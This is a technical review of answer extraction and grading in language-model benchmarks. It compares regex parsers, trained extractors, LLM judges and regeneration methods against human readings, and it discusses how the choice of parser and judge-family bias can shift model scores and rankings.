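Yu and colleagues trained small models to extract answers. They collected responses from ten language models on eight benchmarks, using prompts with and without reasoning, solved examples and format instructions. The answers took four forms: option letters, short texts, category labels and mathematical expressions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled each training response twice with different prompts. People relabelled every mathematics response and every response on which the two runs disagreed. Yu and colleagues then added or removed options in half of the lettered training questions, so that a parser could not rely on there always being four.

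The resulting training set had 26,900 examples, each containing the question, the response, the type of answer and the permitted answers, with the correct extraction as the target. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on these examples. They tested the extractors on 4,961 human-labelled responses to the same benchmarks and 4,482 human-labelled responses to 11 benchmarks that were not in the training set.

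On the unfamiliar benchmarks, the smallest extractor matched the human label 93.4% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter version 95.2%. The best pattern set, from the evaluation framework OpenCompass, reached 74.4%, although it covered only lettered and mathematical answers. Another widely used framework, LM Eval Harness, extracted 75% of mathematical answers correctly on the familiar benchmarks and 21% on the unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues attributed the general decline in the patterns' accuracy to the prompts, which prescribed the form of the answer only for the familiar benchmarks.

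The gap is smaller when the extracted answers are scored. OpenCompass scored 88.7% of responses correctly, and the larger extractor 97.6%. More than half of OpenCompass's extraction errors didn't change the score, because the response was already wrong and OpenCompass extracted either a different wrong answer or nothing.

As an extractor in the study, GPT-4 agreed with people on only 69.6% of the unfamiliar responses, less than the best patterns did, even though its labels had gone into the training set. GPT-4 was given a prompt, while the small models were given thousands of examples of the labelling rules, so part of the gap may come from differences over what counts as the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that a general model needs special training to read answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, models of 12 to 14 billion parameters without such training later did far better, though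 they had the advantage of seeing the reference answer.

### Responses that contradict themselves

Molfese and colleagues found that the main cause of disagreement between xFinder and their annotators was that xFinder extracted a letter where the annotators had written "no valid answer". Some of these responses argued for one option and then stated another. For example, when asked on which continent most Venus figurines were found, a model reasoned that it was Europe but concluded "Answer: B. Africa". Other responses endorsed several options. One response to a question about a cubic function judged all four statements correct.

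To measure the problem, Molfese and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to build two sets of 1,000 responses. For the first set, the model kept the reasoning of a real response but replaced the final answer with one that contradicted that reasoning. For the second, it wrote arguments for several options. People then checked the results by hand. The larger xFinder model labelled 1.9% of the contradictory responses and 10.9% of the multiple-answer ones "no valid answer". The smaller one did so for 0.6% and 0.9%, respectively.

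The figure for contradictory responses depends on how the final answer is defined. Yu and colleagues define it as the single answer that follows the reasoning. By that rule, the final answer in the figurine response is B, and a parser that returns B is correct. Molfese and colleagues' annotators treated the contradiction as cancelling the answer. Both rules are defensible, and they give the figurine response the same score, because B is wrong and "no valid answer" also scores zero. The scores differ only when a model reasons its way to a wrong option and then states the right one. Extracting an answer from the multiple-answer responses is harder to defend, because a text that endorses every option has no final answer under either rule.

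Assigning a letter to a response that has no valid answer can only raise the score. Annotators found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 reasoning responses, and the extractors disagreed with people on about 20, so this error could account for most of the extractors' mistakes under that prompt. If all 20 were errors of this kind and a third of the assigned letters matched the reference answer, accuracy with reasoning would rise by about 2.7 points, which is as large as the 2.3-point benefit of reasoning that xFinder measured. Molfese and colleagues suggest that true accuracy on science and mathematics may be even higher than their figures because extraction is still imperfect, but the main extractor error they found would make measured accuracy too high.

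### When the parser answers the question

Molfese and colleagues also used texts that choose no option with two sets of school science questions, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, as they did with the MMLU-Redux questions described earlier. When a text claimed that one option was easy to identify but did not name it, the larger xFinder still returned a letter for 60% to 68% of ARC-Challenge questions and 36% to 50% of OpenBookQA questions. Those letters were correct 82% to 84% of the time on ARC-Challenge and 77% to 82% on OpenBookQA, compared with 68% to 70% on the harder MMLU-Redux questions.

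Those accuracies are close to what a similar model scores when it takes the tests itself. *EuroLLM-22B* lists Llama 3.1 8B at 84.3% on ARC-Challenge and 68.3% on MMLU, and the larger xFinder is based on the preceding version, Llama 3 8B. The comparison is inexact because the model versions differ, MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU, and the extractor's accuracies cover only the texts it answered. Still, the match is hard to explain unless the extractor used its own knowledge of the questions.

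The smaller extractor again seems to have guessed, since only 23% to 27% of its letters on ARC-Challenge were right.

The human comparisons show little sign of a more worrying error, in which the parser changes an answer that the response stated clearly. With the fixed form, the tested models were wrong on about 42% of questions, or roughly 105 of 250, and the extractors disagreed with people on about 3 responses. Even if the parser turned a wrong answer into a right one in all of those, it would have corrected no more than about 3% of the wrong answers. It is still unclear whether this happens with contradictory responses, because a low rate of "no valid answer" does not show whether the parser followed the stated letter or the reasoning.

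### A small classifier against large judges

The panel's score in *EuroLLM-22B* was within two points of the human score in all twelve comparisons. The only two-point errors were overestimates, for Gemma on MMLU-Pro and Qwen on GPQA. In each case, the panel credited at least 5% of the wrong answers, while the patterns had credited none.

The panel consisted of a Qwen 3 model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nemotron, which Nvidia built from a Llama model, so two of the three tested models had a judge from their own family. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the panel's score was 0.4 points above the human's for Qwen, 0.1 below for Llama, and 0.6 above for Gemma, which had no related judge. These differences show no sign of family preference, but the test could miss a small one. If a judge gave a related model three extra points, the panel's average would rise by only one, and 400 responses per model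 are too few to detect that reliably.

Calling three large models for every response is expensive. *BERT-as-a-Judge* instead trained a classifier with 210 million parameters, which outputs only the probability that a response matches the reference answer. Nemotron supplied about a million training labels. The table shows how often each reader agreed with Nemotron's labels on responses from all 36 models.

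| Benchmark | In training set? | Pattern | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yes | 88.1 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| GPQA | No | 68.0 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (passages) | Yes | 72.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| DROP (passages) | No | 77.0 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 88.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Yes | 73.3 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | No | 87.7 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 89.8 |

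The classifier performs about as well as judges up to 70 times its size on multiple-choice questions and mathematics, and takes about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor. Training matters more than size at this scale. A Qwen 3 model with 600 million parameters agreed with the labels on 50% of MMLU responses before training and 94% after. The general-purpose judges' accuracy levelled off at around 10 billion parameters, and did not improve when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

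Some of these percentages overstate how well the judges perform. BLEURT, an older measure of text similarity, evidently marked almost every answer wrong, because it agreed with the labels on 15% of an easy science benchmark and 80% of AIME 2024. Judges that reach 90.5% on AIME 2024 are therefore only about ten points better than marking every answer wrong. On GPQA, BLEURT scored 68.0%, the same as the pattern parser.

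The classifier was also trained on Nemotron's verdicts and then scored on its agreement with them, which may have given it an advantage over the Qwen and Gemma judges, which were not trained on those verdicts. The results on passage questions are consistent with this, since the classifier beats Gemma 3 12B on both passage benchmarks in its training set and loses to it on the two outside it. Eleven people checked a sample of Nemotron's labels and agreed with 97.5% of them, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports that using the labels introduced no substantial bias. But a 2.5% error rate in the labels is far larger than the 0.1-point gap between the classifier and Qwen 3 14B on MMLU.

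### How far the human readings reach

The human samples are small for each tested model. Molfese and colleagues' 1,000 responses come to 125 per model, and about 31 for each model under each prompt. The 3,212 annotations in *BERT-as-a-Judge* average 89 per model. *EuroLLM-22B* has 400 per model but only 100 per benchmark. Its MMLU reversal is established only for those 100 questions, on which the patterns missed six of Qwen's 85 correct answers. The five-point gap the human reader found between Qwen and Gemma could be chance, since its 95% margin of error is about ten points if the two samples are independent. The model panel's scores on the whole benchmark, 84.0% for Qwen and 80.4% for Gemma, support the human reader's ranking.

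The kappas from Molfese and colleagues are averages over eight models, so they can be high even if an extractor parses one model's answers badly. This is the problem described earlier with pooled audits. For the same reason, none of the overall agreement figures shows whether a parser handles responses from its own model family differently.

The tested models are also a poor match for current systems. Molfese and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and cut responses off at 512 tokens, a few hundred words. *BERT-as-a-Judge* allowed 2,048 tokens, and *EuroLLM-22B* switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Newer models probably follow format instructions more reliably, which would help every parser. But they can also write much longer responses, and in Molfese and colleagues' tests, agreement fell most when models reasoned at length.

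Disagreement among human readers limits all of these figures, and readers disagree more on the hardest responses. With reasoning prompts, two of Molfese and colleagues' annotators differed on about 6 responses in 250, an estimate from only around 50 responses that all four annotators read. In *EuroLLM-22B*, one annotator read each response with the reference answer in view, so the annotator could make the same mistake as the model panel and credit a right answer mentioned in passing. If both made that mistake, the comparison would count it as agreement.

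## Scoring the same responses with different parsers

Researchers can also compare parsers without human readers by re-scoring stored responses with a second parser and comparing the two scores. Because the prompt, the tested model and the responses stay the same, any difference between the scores comes from the parser. Running the whole evaluation again with a new parser would be a weaker test, because models usually choose their words partly at random and would give different responses.

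The true accuracy *a* is the same under both parsers, so the formula for the observed score gives

$$p_2-p_1=a\,(h_2-h_1)+(1-a)\,(f_2-f_1)$$

where the subscripts mark the two parsers. The score rises if the second parser recovers more of the correct answers, or if it credits more of the wrong ones. Re-scoring doesn't reveal which of these happened. To find out, someone has to read the responses on which the two parsers disagree.

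Small differences are easier to detect when both parsers read the same responses. Suppose a model scores 82.5% on the 1,319 GSM8K arithmetic questions with one parser. A second parser accepts all the responses the first marked correct and 46 more, raising the score to 86.0%. The 95% margin of error on that 3.5-point difference is about one point. It would be about 2.8 points if the two scores came from separate sets of questions of the same size.

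### Claude 3 Haiku as a "perfect text parser"

*Let Me Speak Freely?* tested whether language models reason worse when they have to answer in a structured format such as JSON. Its main experiments compared free-text and structured answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A parser that misses free-text answers would make structured formats look better than they are. To avoid this, the study used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers and called it a "perfect text parser". Haiku therefore parsed its own responses as well as those of the other four models.

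The evidence for Haiku's accuracy is indirect, because the study did not compare Haiku with human readers. People read 300 responses, 100 from each of three reasoning tasks, and their readings matched GPT-4 Turbo's on 293 of them (97, 96 and 100 by task). The study then used GPT-4 Turbo as the standard for choosing a cheaper parser. Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B parsed 1,200 responses from six datasets, and Haiku had the highest agreement with GPT-4 Turbo, with a kappa of 0.86.

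A kappa of 0.86 means a lot of disagreement when there are many possible answers. If the figure pools all six datasets, chance agreement is only about 3%, and the two models disagreed on about 14% of responses. Some of these disagreements may be trivial, such as a dollar sign that one model kept. But GPT-4 Turbo's error rate was around 2% in the human check, so Haiku's could be several times higher.

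An appendix compares Haiku with a pattern for parsing GSM8K answers. The pattern accepts only "The final answer is" followed directly by digits, so it finds nothing in "The final answer is $460" and extracts 1 from "The final answer is 1,200".

| Tested model | Pattern | Rank | Haiku as parser | Rank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4 | 2 | 85.8 | 2 | 18.4 |
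| Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 3 | 55.7 | 5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7 | 4 | 75.5 | 3 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8 | 5 | 69.3 | 4 | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 6 | 52.4 | 6 | 42.0 |

Parsing the responses with Haiku instead of the pattern raises scores by 3.5 to 43.5 points. Llama 3 8B leads Gemini by 21 points when the pattern is the parser but trails it by almost 14 when Haiku is. Gemma's lead over Haiku's own answers shrinks from 15 points to 0.2, or about three questions.

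The second set of scores isn't entirely reliable either. In the paper's main results, where Haiku was also the parser, free-text answers from Gemini score 89.3% on GSM8K and those from Llama 74.7%, each about 20 points higher than in the appendix. Scores for the other three models included in both differ by about a point or less. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and variation between prompts is unlikely to be the cause, since the main scores for Gemini and Llama varied by less than a point across prompts. Gemini ranks fourth in the appendix and first in the main results, so the table is better evidence that the pattern missed many answers than of how the models truly rank.

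The parser also affects the answer to the paper's main question. With the pattern, free-text answers score lower than JSON answers for GPT-3.5 Turbo (43.7 against 49.3), Llama 3 8B (46.9 against 48.9) and Gemma 2 9B (82.5 against 84.2). With Haiku as the parser, the free-text answers score higher for all three. The comparison is rough because each JSON score is an average over nine prompts, while the pattern scores come from one answer format. Still, an evaluator who used only the strict pattern could have concluded that JSON helps these models.

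Parsing also lowered some of the JSON scores. About 60% of Haiku's JSON responses to GSM8K had parsing errors, and its score fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4%. If those errors were equally common among right and wrong answers, Haiku would have scored about 59% without them, so they would account for about 35 of the 63 lost points. By the same calculation, parsing errors would account for about 14 of Llama's 26 lost points but almost none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 27, because only 0.13% of its JSON responses had errors. The paper concludes that parsing errors are not the main reason for the lower structured scores. That fits GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on this benchmark they would explain slightly more than half of the loss for Haiku and Llama.

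*Let Me Speak Freely?* does not test for self-preference. When Haiku replaced the pattern as the parser, its own score rose by 18.4 points, which was less than the rise for three other models and more than the rise for two. This doesn't measure favouritism, because the gain depends mainly on how often the pattern missed an answer. The comparison of candidate parsers came closer, since all three candidates were also tested models and parsed the same responses. Separate agreement figures for each model's responses might have shown whether a parser disagreed with GPT-4 Turbo more often on its own text, but the paper reports only overall figures.

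### Hand-written patterns against Haiku

In *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 reply to *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Kurt re-scored some of that paper's stored responses with patterns he wrote himself. He works for .txt, which sells tools for structured generation, which forces a model's output to fit a set form. He therefore had a commercial interest in showing that structured formats do no harm and that the free-text scores had depended on a second model.

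The responses came from Llama 3 8B on the Last Letter task, in which the model is given four names and has to join their last letters, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. Its instructions were to finish with "The final answer is" and the answer. A strict pattern matching "answer is" followed by four letters gave 35% accuracy. Haiku's extractions gave 57%. Kurt then looked at the answers that the strict pattern had missed, such as "e-S-S-E" and "AAA R", and added four patterns to match them. The extended set gave 61%.

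The jump from 35% to 57% or 61% is convincing because the missed answers he lists are plainly answers. The patterns' four-point lead over Haiku is weaker evidence, since it amounts to about six responses on a 150-question test. He also wrote the patterns after seeing the misses and tested them on the same responses, so they may do worse on new ones.

A higher score could also come from crediting wrong answers. The patterns don't check where the answer ends, so a wrong answer of NRDNA would count as NRDN. One of the added patterns matches the words "Concatenating them is", which can belong to an intermediate step that the model later corrects. A wrong response is unlikely to contain the right four letters by chance, so most of the extra credit is probably deserved. But nobody read the disputed responses, so the result doesn't establish that the patterns extract answers more accurately than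 Haiku.

Kurt also generated new responses after fixing a flaw in the prompt: its solved example had only two names, although every question had four. With a four-name example, the strict pattern scored 65% and the extended patterns 66%, a gap of 1 point compared with 26 on the stored responses. This isn't re-scoring, because the responses changed too, but it suggests that a clearer prompt can matter as much as a better parser.

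All the stored responses in his comparison came from one model, Llama. Patterns that fit Llama's responses would need more work to fit Gemini's or Mistral's. The comparison also can't show whether Haiku favours its own responses, because none were included.

### Five reasoning models under different rules

A parser has more text to misread when a model reasons at length. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied several patterns to responses from five such open models. Three were Qwen 3 models with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters. The other two were 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, one built on Llama (R1-Llama below) and one on Qwen 3 (R1-Qwen3).

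On MMLU, which of the three Qwen 3 models scored highest depended on the parsing pattern. The smallest model scored highest with two patterns adapted from LM Eval Harness, and the middle one scored highest with two improved patterns. A fifth method added a format instruction to the prompt, so its scores come from different responses and do not show the effect of the parser alone.

The differences on GSM8K are larger. The strict and flexible patterns in the table come from LM Eval Harness, and the phrase pattern accepts many variants of "the answer is".

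| How the answer was found | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 8B | R1-Llama | R1-Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flexible pattern | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Phrase pattern | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Regeneration | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

R1-Llama leads Qwen 3 32B by 36 points with the flexible pattern but trails it by more than 26 with the phrase pattern. Moving from the flexible to the phrase pattern raises all three Qwen 3 scores by more than 50 points but lowers both DeepSeek scores, so neither pattern is consistently more lenient.

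The last row shows Jo and colleagues' proposed method. After a model responds, it receives the original question, its own response and the word "Answer:", and produces a short final answer with its reasoning mode switched off. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator takes the option the model gives the highest probability. On MMLU, this method raised each model's score by 1.2 to 5 points over the score from its best pattern, and ranked the Qwen 3 models in order of size.

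Jo and colleagues regard the new order as a sign that the method works, because larger models in a family usually do better. This is weak evidence, because a regenerator is given the question and can answer it without relying on the response, which a larger model would also do better. The method also returns an answer when the response has none. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses hit the length limit before the reasoning ended, and many of these should count as having no valid answer.

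Human readings give better support for regeneration. For 300 MMLU responses on which the patterns and regeneration disagreed, regeneration matched the human reading far more often. In a similar check of disagreements on GSM8K, regeneration was correct in 16.3% of cases and the patterns in 6.1%. Both were wrong in the remaining 77.6%.

In an appendix to the study, every regenerator reads every tested model's MMLU responses. The first row below gives the range for three regenerators with about a billion parameters or fewer.

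| Regenerator | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 8B | R1-Llama | R1-Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 86.3–86.9 | 84.4–84.9 | 81.8–82.5 | 67.5–68.9 | 79.6–80.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 87.1 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 71.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 82.0 |
| R1-Llama | 87.0 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 68.8 | 80.2 |
| R1-Qwen3 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 70.9 | 80.7 |

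Seven of the eight regenerators rank the five models identically, and the eighth swaps two of them by a margin of 0.1 points. The choice of regenerator affects the ranking much less than the choice of pattern did.

The table also allows a rough test for self-preference. Some regenerators give higher scores to all models, and some tested models score higher with all regenerators. After both effects are subtracted in the lower five rows, a model's score for its own responses is on average 0.2 points below what would be expected from the rest of the table, ranging from 1.8 points below for R1-Llama to 0.9 above for R1-Qwen3. This gives no sign of general self-preference, but the test covers only five models, four of them related to Qwen 3, and it compares scores without checking which readings were right.

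A different bias is more visible. R1-Llama scores 2.4 to 3.7 points higher when the Qwen 3 models parse its responses than when it parses them itself, while the three Qwen 3 models change one another's scores by at most 0.4 points. The small regenerators don't produce a similar increase for R1-Llama. Strong regenerators may sometimes answer the question themselves, which would help R1-Llama most because it is the weakest model tested and has the most wrong answers to replace. Stronger models may also be better at reading a muddled response, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

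Jo and colleagues recommend that each tested model regenerate its own answers, because they consider giving a final answer part of the ability under test. This prevents a stronger model from adding its own knowledge. But each tested model then has a different parser, with its own hit rate and false credit rate.

The same study shows that a model can grade answers very badly when it compares them with a reference. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, R1-Llama's answers scored 1.3% with Qwen 3 32B as the grader, 18% to 19% with the two smaller Qwen 3 models, and 93.1% with R1-Llama itself. R1-Llama accepted between 87.5% and 93.9% of every model's answers, so the high score it gave itself is not a sign of extreme self-preference. A human check of 100 answers confirmed that Qwen 3 32B repeatedly rejected correct answers and that R1-Llama tended to accept everything. The 8-billion-parameter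 Qwen 3 model gave far more plausible scores than the 32-billion one, so choosing a larger grader would not have prevented the error.

### Number formats in eleven languages

A parser can also distort comparisons between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) studied MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. Eleven models scored between 94% and 99% in English, but most did much worse in French. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

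Part of the gap came from the pattern, which the researchers had copied from a public version of the benchmark on the data science competition site Kaggle. The pattern treated a full stop as a decimal point and removed any zeros after it. French responses often used a full stop to separate thousands, so 2.000, meaning two thousand, became 2. The pattern also required a set word such as "Answer" before the number and did not handle Bengali numerals.

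Peter and colleagues wrote a more tolerant pattern that takes the last number in the response and converts Bengali numerals. They also corrected faulty translations but report the effect of each change separately. The table shows results for six of the eleven models on the original questions, so only the pattern differs.

| Tested model | French, old pattern | French, new pattern | Bengali, old pattern | Bengali, new pattern |
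|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.8 | 90.0 | 45.2 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.8 |

In French, Claude Haiku 4.5 moves from sixth of the eleven models to first, and GPT-5 from tenth to joint sixth. The top four models in the new order are within 0.4 points, or one question, of each other, so their exact order means little. But the old pattern put DeepSeek V3 ahead of GPT-5 by 11 points, and the new one leaves a gap of about one point. Gemma 3 27B gains 41 points in Bengali, mostly because it wrote its answers in Bengali numerals.

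The new pattern made no difference for any of the eleven models in German, Russian, Thai or Chinese. The German result is surprising because German also uses a full stop to separate thousands, but the models may have left the separator out more often in German than in French. The effect depends on how a particular model writes numbers in a particular language, so a parser that works well in one language still needs checking in others.

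The parser's effect also depends on how the questions are worded. The new pattern raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 7.2 points on the corrected Bengali questions, compared with 1.2 points on the original ones.

Peter and colleagues didn't use a model parser or have people check the extracted numbers, and they acknowledge that the new pattern can extract the wrong value. It would fail on the response about Maya's pens, which ends by mentioning a class of 30. Still, GPT-5 had scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English, and changing the parser removes 10 points of that gap. Correcting the questions as well reduces it to 1.2 points.

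### A field name and a decision line

Re-scoring can produce even larger differences when a parser relies on a fixed label. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to name the type and severity of the threat in a security log. On the same 50 outputs, the model's accuracy on threat type was 0% with a strict parser and 76% with a tolerant one.

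The strict parser searched for the label "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type". The severity label has no underscore, so both parsers could read it. Severity accuracy was 58% with each. Garware and Zisad use the severity result as a control and attribute the whole 76-point difference to the mismatched label.

That goes slightly too far, because the tolerant parser also converts detailed threat names into broad categories, so that "SQL injection – union" counts as "SQL injection". The strict parser would have rejected such an answer even with the right label. The label explains why the strict score was exactly zero, but some of the 76 points may come from more lenient matching. A third run with the corrected label and the original matching would have separated the two effects.

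The tolerant parser's errors also look odd. The model got every example right in ten categories and every example wrong in the other three: reconnaissance, brute force and credential stuffing. Garware and Zisad argue that these attacks leave similar traces in a log, but a fault in the conversion to broad categories could produce the same all-or-nothing result. Each failed category has only four examples, so reading the 12 outputs would quickly show which explanation is right.

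In other evaluations, a model looks more cautious when the parser fails to read its answer. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked models questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. Each model had to make a prediction, search for more information or decline. One parser accepted only a line that began with "DECISION:", while a more tolerant one also accepted "RESPONSE:" and a few similar labels.

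The two parsers gave results up to 100 points apart for individual combinations of model and condition. Aggarwal counts an unreadable reply as one in which the model did not commit to a prediction. If a model always wrote "RESPONSE:" before its prediction, it would appear never to commit under the strict parser and always to commit under the tolerant one. A parse failure on an ordinary benchmark makes a model look less able, but here it hides the behaviour the study is trying to detect. Aggarwal reports results from both parsers for every model, so readers can see which findings depend on the choice of parser.

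### When only the parse rate is known

Some studies record how often a parser found an answer but do not apply a second parser. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) asked eight models to answer in a clipped style without articles or prepositions, to reduce the cost of output. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, this appeared to raise the accuracy of a small Gemma 4 model from 36.5% to 71.9%, but the share of responses in which the parser found an answer also rose, from 49% to 88%.

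Dividing accuracy by the parse rate gives an estimate of how much the model itself improved. Among the parsed responses, about 74% of those in full sentences and about 82% of the clipped ones were correct, so by this measure the improvement is 8 points instead of 35. The estimate is rough because the responses that the pattern couldn't read may have been to harder questions.

A parse rate can also be low because responses contain no answer. Full-sentence responses had a limit of 400 tokens, roughly 300 words, and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning with the answer on the last line, so some may have reached the limit before giving an answer. If so, the clipped style helped the model finish, which is a real benefit but a different one from better reasoning. Re-scoring the stored responses with a model parser could help show how many contained an answer that the pattern missed.

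Adeyemi and colleagues report an accuracy gain only if the pattern found an answer in at least 95% of the full-sentence responses. Of the 80 combinations of model, benchmark and compression type, 45 fell short. The lowest parse rate was 3.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on multiple-choice common-sense questions with no instruction about answer format. This model is far more capable than most of those in the earlier re-scoring studies. Removing articles and prepositions from the questions seemed to raise its accuracy by 5 points, but Adeyemi and colleagues attribute this to the low parse rate.

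## What published benchmarks and tools use to read answers

Changing the parser can move a score by tens of points, so two published scores are hard to compare unless the same parser or grader produced both. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* includes the scoring method among the set-up choices that can change a result. For example, two companies currently use different judges for GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks about long professional documents. Surge AI, which created it, uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Artificial Analysis, which publishes model comparisons, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, partly because the judges differ and partly because the models receive the documents in different forms.

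### Defaults and fallbacks in common tools

Many evaluators start from public code and inherit its choices. The table describes four such tools as their code stood in 2025. LM Eval Harness is a framework from the non-profit EleutherAI, and Inspect is a similar framework from the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's simple-evals is a small collection of scripts, including one for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions with its own scoring scripts.

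| Tool and task | Parser or grader | What it sees | If it finds no answer or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Eval Harness, GSM8K | Strict and flexible patterns | The response | The question scores zero |
| simple-evals, multiple choice | A pattern for "Answer:" and a letter | The response | The question scores zero |
| simple-evals, SimpleQA | GPT-4o | Question, response, reference answer | The question counts as not attempted |
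| Humanity's Last Exam | o3-mini, an OpenAI model | Question, response, reference answer | The judge records "None" as the answer |
| Inspect, model-graded questions | A model the evaluator names, or else the model under test | Question, response, reference answer or criterion | The question counts as incorrect |

If GPT-4o's output contains no readable grade, the SimpleQA script falls back to recording that the tested model did not attempt the question. This can make a model look cautious even when it gave a confident wrong answer.

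The prompt for the Humanity's Last Exam judge requires it to write down the answer it extracted before giving a verdict, and forbids it to solve the problem. People can then check the extracted answer against the response. But the prompt also includes the reference answer, so the judge could still credit a correct answer that the response only mentions in passing.

For competition mathematics, simple-evals uses a pattern to extract the text after "Answer:", then uses a GPT-4 model to check whether that text is equivalent to the reference answer. The model receives only these two expressions, so it can't credit anything else in the response.

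Inspect's default matters most when an evaluator compares several models, because each model grades its own answers unless the evaluator names a grader. If two models both answer 60% of questions correctly and both accept 95% of their correct answers, but one accepts 2% of its wrong answers and the other 10%, their observed scores are 57.8% and 61.0%. This gap can arise without self-preference, because the second model might be just as lenient with other models' answers. Naming one grader for all the models fixes this problem, and only the model chosen as grader could then favor its own answers.

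### A random letter when extraction fails

MMLU-Pro's scoring script picks an option at random when its patterns find no answer letter in a response. *ABCD* describes this fallback as standard for multiple-choice benchmarks. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model gains about one percentage point for every 10% of its responses in which the patterns find no letter. One pattern parser found no answer in 16.1% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's MMLU-Pro responses. At that rate, the random picks would add about 1.6 percentage points to the model's score.

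Whether the model deserves those points depends on what the unread responses contained. If half of them stated the right answer, scoring them all zero would lower the model's score by 8 points, and guessing would restore only 1.6. If they all stopped before reaching an answer, the model would deserve none of the 1.6 points.

Guessing also adds noise to the score. On the full benchmark of about 12,000 questions, the 95% range is only about ±0.2 points. On a sample of 250 questions, the same failure rate means about 40 guesses, and the range widens to about ±1.5 points.

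More seriously, the fallback can hide a broken parser. A model whose answers the patterns never recognised would score about 10%, which looks like the score of a very weak model, whereas a zero would probably make someone read the responses. An evaluator who keeps the random fallback can avoid this by reporting the share of guessed answers next to the score.

*ABCD*'s own protocol has models write out the full text of an option. When its patterns fail, *ABCD* uses the last sentence of the response, which at least comes from the model. It reports that this fallback was rarely needed.

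### Who grades the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations into one score. Version 5.0 appeared in late October or on 1 November 2026. Raschka still recorded version 4.3.2 scores in an online gallery of model designs on 24 October and added the new ones on 1 November. The details here are for version 5.0.1.

| How the answers are scored | Evaluations | Share of the index |
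|---|---|---|
| One OpenAI model grades, in one case alongside tests | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode | 45% |
| Judges from three developers | AA-Briefcase | 15% |
| Tests, checks on the final state of the software, or an official grading server | Two Terminal-Bench sets, AutomationBench, CritPt | 40% |

GPT-5.6 Luna grades the first three evaluations in the top row. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and Artificial Analysis scores it with the official Humanity's Last Exam judge prompt. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, combines tests with a rubric that GPT-6 Luna applies.

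Artificial Analysis also ranks OpenAI's models. If the OpenAI graders gave those models two extra points on all four evaluations, their index scores would rise by 0.9 points. The true effect could be zero. The tests in FrontierCode also limit how much a lenient grader could add to a model's score on that evaluation.

For AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini models to reduce judges' bias towards their own model families. The system assigns each check or comparison to one of the three judges instead of having them vote. The same judge always handles a given rubric check, which keeps rubric scores comparable between models. Like the panel in *EuroLLM-22B*, this setup reduces family preference but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.5 is both a rubric judge and a tested model, so it could favour its own answers as well as those of other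 GPT models.

The GDP.pdf judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the name of the model that wrote the answer. This prevents favouritism based on the name, but would not prevent favouritism based on wording or style.

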